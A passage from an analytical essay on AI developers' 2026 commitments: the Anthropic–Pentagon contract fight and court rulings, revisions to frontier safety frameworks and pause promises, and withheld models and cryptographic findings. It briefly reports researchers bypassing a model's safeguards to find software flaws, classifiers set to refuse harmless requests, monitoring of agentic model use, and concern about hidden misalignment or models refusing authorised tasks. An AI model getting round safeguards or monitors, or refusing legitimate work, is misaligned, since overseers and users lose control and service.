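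OpenAI published further clauses on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman conceded the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had reportedly not signed the revision by the next day (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

| Subject | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, added 2 March | Google, April |
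|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even if legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | None that take humans out of the loop entirely | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control | No change | "Should not be used for" weapons without appropriate human oversight |
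| What the company can check | Nothing | Use on its own cloud systems, with filters and cleared staff | No use by military intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Little, according to a former employee |

The word "unconstrained" made OpenAI's first surveillance clause very weak, because almost any rule on monitoring counts as a constraint. The March text is much better because it mentions commercially acquired data, the gap Amodei had described, and omits the word "mass", so it also covers the tracking of a single person. In both respects it is more explicit than Anthropic's limit.

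However, the clause bans only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, which may not cover information that a model gathers without being asked. A Pentagon lawyer could also argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to what is already illegal. The wording allows that reading, even though it would make the mention of bought data nearly pointless, since buying the data is mostly legal.

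The weapons clause has a similar weakness, because it applies only where law or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says later changes can't loosen the clause because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The only dated Pentagon policy in the published clauses is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which OpenAI cites for its testing requirements. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, which its cloud-only contract rules out. The cloud-only limit would prevent the model's use in a drone that fights without a connection, but perhaps not in a system where a distant model picks targets over a network.

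OpenAI is better placed than Anthropic to enforce its limits because it runs its own filters, keeps cleared engineers involved and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. Anthropic had clearer wording but no way to tell whether the Pentagon was following it. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal message, for which Anthropic later apologised. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right because the work is classified. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that even the contract records of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI became public only after The Intercept sued for them.

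Employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side. Almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, according to Townhall. In the California lawsuit, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage debate among the people who best understand how others could misuse the technology. Staff of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the Washington case. Unlike Google after the Maven protest, neither company gave up its Pentagon work, but OpenAI revised its terms within days. The Decoder attributes the revision to criticism from employees and to customers who cancelled ChatGPT and switched to Claude.

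### Should a supplier set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point more calmly in a post that MeriTalk quotes, saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

This argument is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own moral code into its contracts, a commander might have to check several codes during an attack. Michael said, for example, that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but such a call would have given it a say in a live operation.

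Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and didn't want that role. Its limits ruled out two broad kinds of use, and the Pentagon knew about them when it agreed to buy. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, so the supplier has no veto. This is the best reply to Hegseth, although it is weaker once the customer depends on the product. The Pentagon had been using Claude for mission-critical work and allowed itself about six months to replace it.

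Amodei also argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Congress never decided to let the military use software to build profiles of Americans from purchased data. It wrote the relevant laws before this was practical, and members of both parties have since objected to the purchases. Hegseth set the "any lawful use" rule in a memo. If the aim is for elected representatives to decide, a new law would be better than a contract term imposed by a cabinet secretary.

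Anthropic defended its proposed limits on weapons by claiming knowledge more than authority. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from understanding how Claude behaves and fails, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. A manufacturer is well placed to say what its product can't do reliably, but it has no such expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow, so on surveillance Anthropic had to rely on its right to decline the work.

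### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than other opaque AI models. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic couldn't be trusted. Lin doubted that officials believed this, since they were still discussing sensitive work involving the company's newer Mythos model. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

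The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). At the hearing in May, he had said that the AI of three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

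Katsas raised a fair concern about future models, since testing today's Claude reveals little about its successor. But the concern also applies to other developers. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's contract gives it full control over its safeguards. Anthropic differed mainly in that it had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. If an open refusal counts as a sign of possible sabotage, other developers have a reason to keep their objections private or not to raise them.

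On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Lin rejected the wider bans, but the government was expected to fight that ruling, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

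### The price of refusing

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked whether it was safe to keep working with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract dropped Claude from its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

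The actual loss was probably much smaller, because Lin suspended the wider bans after a month. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Amodei had said that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected, and the appeals judges cited this remark in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The refusal also brought in customers, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store. But when he refused, Amodei could not have counted on a judge suspending the bans or on new subscribers, and the company did lose its Pentagon business.

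By the standard applied to the other promises, these limits have held. Anthropic still states them and kept them despite a threat that could have cost it billions. It had given up most of its other restrictions during the same negotiations, so this judgment applies only to the two it refused to give up.

The military still had other language models to use after Anthropic's refusal. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October and was deploying other frontier models adapted for military use. Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months. OpenAI took over work that Anthropic had refused, much as another team continued YOLO after Joseph Redmon stopped. That team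 did not repeat Redmon's warning, but the publicity around Anthropic's refusal helped push OpenAI to accept an explicit limit on surveillance with purchased data.

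## Frontier developers' promises to pause

On 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its contract limits, the company published a rewritten safety framework, its policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic kept the two contract limits but gave up an older promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Keeping a promise to pause could hurt a developer's business more than any other part of such a policy, because the developer may have to wait while its rivals release better models.

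### How a safety framework works

A developer first names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The developer then tests its models for signs of these capabilities.

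Next, the developer lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold. For weapons of this kind, Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It also has controls to stop anyone stealing the model's weights. Finally, the developer says what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published one by 2025.

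The tests are the least certain step. They can show that a model has a capability, but a poor result doesn't prove that it lacks one, since a better prompt might have produced a better result. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that some of its tests hadn't used basic techniques for improving a model's performance. A developer may therefore have to act because it can't rule out a capability, even if no test has shown it.

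### Astra, from test to release

OpenAI had to do this in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

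On 7 August, after internal tests of a model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also isolated the computers on which Astra ran code and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly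 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. The company released Astra two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The process took 27 days.

This is good evidence that a framework can make a developer slow down. But OpenAI also attributes the slowdown to its agents' recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in, so outsiders can't tell how much the framework alone would have slowed OpenAI down.

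OpenAI also judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had objected that the policy does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

### What became of Anthropic's pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter requirements than the one below. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the system required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what other developers did.

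In May 2025, after several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But that version also relaxed the security standard for the third safety level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the third level for the first time, meeting the security standard partly because it had been relaxed.

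Anthropic's February 2026 version divides the old promise in two. It lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to have whatever its rivals do, and separately the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic writes of the stricter set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

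- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, although that is when the industry would most need somebody to slow down. The promises also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, and it admits that it will often lack this information. The old policy treated a lack of evidence that a model was safe as a reason to stop, but the new one removes the obligation to stop when Anthropic lacks evidence about competitors.

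Anthropic can still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so in other situations. In November 2026 it delayed a new model by six weeks. But outsiders can no longer point to a general promise and ask why Anthropic hasn't paused.

The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic must submit the report to outside reviewers if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes many graded claims, for example that severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely", and lists reasons why the claims might be wrong. This gives critics more to examine than a statement that a model has passed its tests.

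Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to find ways around its own weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic was moderately confident of success, and missing the goal would have embarrassed the company but would not have stopped a model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

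### OpenAI's clause on rivals and Google DeepMind's framework

OpenAI made its promise depend on rivals' actions ten months before Anthropic did. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* links the clause to growing competition.

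OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's revision. OpenAI can invoke the clause only after a rival has released something dangerous, and it must say that it is doing so. Anthropic dropped its general promise because it expected careless rivals to overtake a developer that paused, though it conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen".

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. The original framework had rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under the revised framework, that ability would no longer trigger any safeguard. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, and thought OpenAI should still do its share even though society also needed other defences against persuasion.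 The revision did, however, give much more attention to models that might act against OpenAI's wishes inside the company.

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024. The second version came out on 4 February 2025, the day Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), sets critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind can't release a model broadly until an internal body has approved a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable.

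*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, welcomes a stricter security standard that covers insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Anthropic had loosened its own standard on insiders a year earlier. The analysis finds the new governance section thin and notes that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

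These appear to be the latest published versions as of December 2026:

| Developer | Latest version | What it promises if safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (8 July 2026) | To delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors are demonstrably careful |
| OpenAI | 2 (15 April 2025) | To hold back release at the High level, and unprotected development at the Critical level, unless a rival's release leads it to adjust the rules |
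| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (17 April 2026) | To hold back broad release until an internal body approves the safety case |

OpenAI's version is the oldest. In May 2026, the company published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, but called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). After the Astra tests, it announced that it would revise the framework to cover all of training.

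### Clarifying a promise or escaping it

Developers describe their frameworks as living documents, and a policy written in 2023 was bound to need changes. Some revisions only clarify a developer's existing duties, but others permit conduct that the old version prohibited.

| Revision | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests every six months instead of every three | Releases it from a small cost |
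| Anthropic, March 2025: no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Releases it from a cost |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | Releases it from a cost |
| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust requirements after a rival's release | Releases it from a cost in one situation |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion no longer tracked | Releases it from a possible cost |
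| Anthropic, February 2026: duty to delay depends on competitors | Releases it from a large cost |
| Anthropic, February 2026: regular risk reports | Adds a cost |
| Anthropic, April 2026: states that it may pause even when not obliged to | Clarifies |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: stricter security standard | Adds a cost |
| Anthropic, July 2026: unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Releases it from a small cost |

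There were respectable reasons for several of the releases. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams rush, and its latest tests had been only three days late. Its first policy also called for a safety buffer, so that a model could grow sixfold in effective computing power before reaching a dangerous level, but nobody could measure such a buffer reliably. Anthropic also came to think that a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own required stricter safeguards earlier than the danger justified. A developer that followed such rules strictly might have paused for no good reason.

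However, poorly specified thresholds are a reason to rewrite them. They don't explain why Anthropic removed the duty to pause when a model crosses a well-chosen threshold.

Critics can also point to the timing. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached it. Crossing that threshold required only a written case about the risks of misalignment, so the old policy was probably not about to halt Anthropic's training. But the company was approaching capabilities for which the policy would require more.

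By the standard applied to the earlier promises, Anthropic has abandoned its unconditional promise to pause. OpenAI's promise has eroded, because the company still makes it but has narrowed it, as Amazon did with its moratorium on police use. But OpenAI kept the narrower promise in August, at real expense. Google DeepMind's promise hasn't been publicly tested in this way, so it's too early to say that it has held.

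### Does a lone pause help?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider that competition had increased and effective regulation was lacking.

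A pause at Anthropic would not stop OpenAI or Google, and might leave customers with less careful suppliers. Computer vision's record offers some support for this view. Other teams improved YOLO without Joseph Redmon, and Clearview sold the kind of face search that Google and Facebook had declined to release.

But Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause. OpenAI slowed down for about a month, then released what it called its most capable broadly deployed model. It complained of great cost and delay, but it remained among the leading developers. Nobody has tried a year-long pause, which might well end differently. A policy could have still required an unconditional pause of weeks or months and made only longer pauses depend on what competitors do.

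The more serious problem is that if each developer promises to be careful only as long as its rivals are, one careless release can free all of them from their promises. Each developer also decides for itself whether its rivals are being careful, with limited information and a commercial interest in the answer.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gives Anthropic credit in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for being honest about its constraints, which it considers better than making a promise the company would not keep. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports a harsher reaction from outsiders. Many thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that AI companies' safety promises were worthless. They asked why anyone else should make this promise if the developer best known for caution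 could not.

Both reactions can be right. An honest statement is more useful to a government deciding whether to legislate than a promise that a company would break under pressure. But people had relied on the promise when deciding how far to trust Anthropic, and the company changed it before its rivals had forced it to.

A pause has since become harder to justify to investors. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion. The day before, critics published a statement on the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which reports these events, is a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement.

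### Promises made to governments

Developers have made other promises jointly, at the request of governments. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested before release, to protect unreleased weights and to help people recognise AI-generated content, but they did not promise to pause.

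*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric for eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. Some of the eleven may have had good security without disclosing it, so the scores are a better measure of what the public can verify than of what the companies did.

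At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, and four more joined them later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR counted twelve published frameworks, which suggests that many of the twenty companies had not published one by 2025. A published framework is also weak evidence of compliance, because each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic signed at Seoul, and its current policy is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy models above the threshold, unless a company may raise its threshold when its rivals are careless.

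The most recent joint promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a slightly different list of nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies.

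The developers agreed to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training, and mentioned "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, but they did not agree on when to use them. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the developers' own promise to support independent testing applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as weak. The firmest clause commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, and to have independent third parties check their compliance, but it adds little in countries that have no such standards.

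Amodei now wants the law to require the kind of pause that Anthropic no longer promises. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he favours rules that would block the training and release of new models until their developers have matching safeguards. Under these rules, Congress would empower a federal centre to decide when a pause is warranted. Microsoft's Brad Smith asked Congress for a law on face recognition in 2020 for much the same reason, but Microsoft kept its own restriction while it waited for one.

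## Models and findings withheld from release

A developer that continues training models can still choose not to release them. It gives up less this way than by pausing, because it can still use a model or sell it to selected customers. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with a language model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld models and research findings that could help attackers break into computers, and the US government began imposing its own restrictions.

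### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version with 124 million weights. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or post abuse automatically on social media. It released versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November.

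Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners looked for signs of misuse. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version could still change its plans for the largest version.

VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had replicated GPT-2 since February. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August. It had kept to its timetable anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

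It is hard to tell whether the delay did any good. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, which could mean that its caution worked or that the danger was small to begin with. The smaller versions were also a poor guide to what people might do with the largest. But replicating GPT-2 took expertise and computing power, so the delay probably kept the model from ordinary spammers longer than from research groups. OpenAI lost little money by waiting, since it was not selling GPT-2.

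A staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased material secret. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as an online service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

### Mythos Preview and its successors

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The company published a 244-page document on the model's abilities and tests but did not put the model on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published such a document for a model it was keeping off the market.

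Anthropic gave access to organisations that could fix the flaws. Its *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners were to use the model for defence. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and otherwise charged $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

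By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations, once each had met its security requirements. It saw the arrangement as a head start for defenders and expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had built either. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with what it called its strongest safeguards ever. Testers had been attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the earlier statement was either very cautious or already out of date. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

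Classifiers are among Fable's most important safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that anyone who finds a small gap in them should get only harmless answers. As a result, Fable refuses some reasonable requests from honest users. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, and admits that this harms its relations with customers.

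Anthropic still separates the two kinds of model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for the latest version, at about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI similarly limited the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

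The restriction on Mythos has held so far. Eight months after the first announcement, a customer still needs Anthropic's approval to use the version with fewer safeguards. But Anthropic gives up only part of the market, because it sells the same underlying model to everyone else under the name Fable.

### Why a company can recall a hosted model

People who use Fable send requests to computers that run the model for Anthropic, and they receive only its answers, not its weights. Anthropic can therefore add a classifier, close a customer's account or switch the model off for everyone, even months after release.

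A developer can no longer withhold a model once people have downloaded the weights. They can keep running it on their own computers after the developer has changed its mind. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control as soon as they publish the weights. Microsoft and Duke had the same difficulty with their image datasets.

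A company loses control over a hosted model if somebody steals the weights, and it can't take back answers that users have already received. But it still has far more control than the creators of a public dataset do, as the US government showed in June 2026 by making Anthropic use that control.

### A voluntary framework, then export controls

In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, would decide which models the framework would cover. Developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government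 to choose those partners.

The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way, because the order cites no law that would permit one.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing authority to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it had to cut off everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that it did so late that evening. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days.

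The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's tests are right, the controls kept very little from attackers, who could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

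Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that the decision followed no transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases, since no company can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce secretary's letter telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. The models had therefore been under a licensing requirement for 18 days, less than a month after Trump's order had disclaimed one.

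In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless requests more often. The company promised to give officials more access to powerful models before release, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

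OpenAI also came under pressure, and on 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". RANE warned that such restrictions could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals.

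The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers or whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

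VandeHei considers this smart and proactive, and it may well have prevented harm. But it makes voluntary restraint much harder to judge, because when a developer now delays a model or limits which customers get it, outsiders often can't tell whether the company chose to or an agency told it to.

### Cryptographic findings

Developers can also withhold what their models discover. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described weaknesses that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview in two methods of protecting data. Neither finding affected a system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

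In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

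The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause in the research.

According to a New York Times account summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request. VandeHei writes that Google had also reported progress, though less of it, and that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. Some intelligence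 officials feared that China might steal the research.

Anthropic and OpenAI defended continued testing by citing Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The weaknesses are already in the mathematics, whether or not honest researchers look for them, and finding them early gives defenders time to replace the vulnerable methods. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that this is a good time for AI to test whether new algorithms are sound, because much of the internet is about to move to them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

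Goldwasser's argument resembles the usual objection to Joseph Redmon's refusal, that somebody else will do the work. It is stronger here because the research also helps the people at risk. A bank that learns of a weakness can change its encryption, whereas pedestrians get no protection from a better pedestrian detector. The argument doesn't address the officials' fear of theft, since a spy who copies a finished method doesn't need to repeat the research. How safe it is to continue therefore depends on how well the companies guard their results, which outsiders can't check. The argument also doesn't require the companies to publish their methods, and the companies and the NSA seem to agree on that point.

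### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model protects the public only until somebody else releases a similar one. An open-weight replacement is the most worrying, because its developer can't restrict it later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading open-weight models on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. In October, Barry made a similar comparison for cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

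| Comparison | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|
| Raschka: best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka: best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Mozilla: length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| Barry: cybersecurity (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

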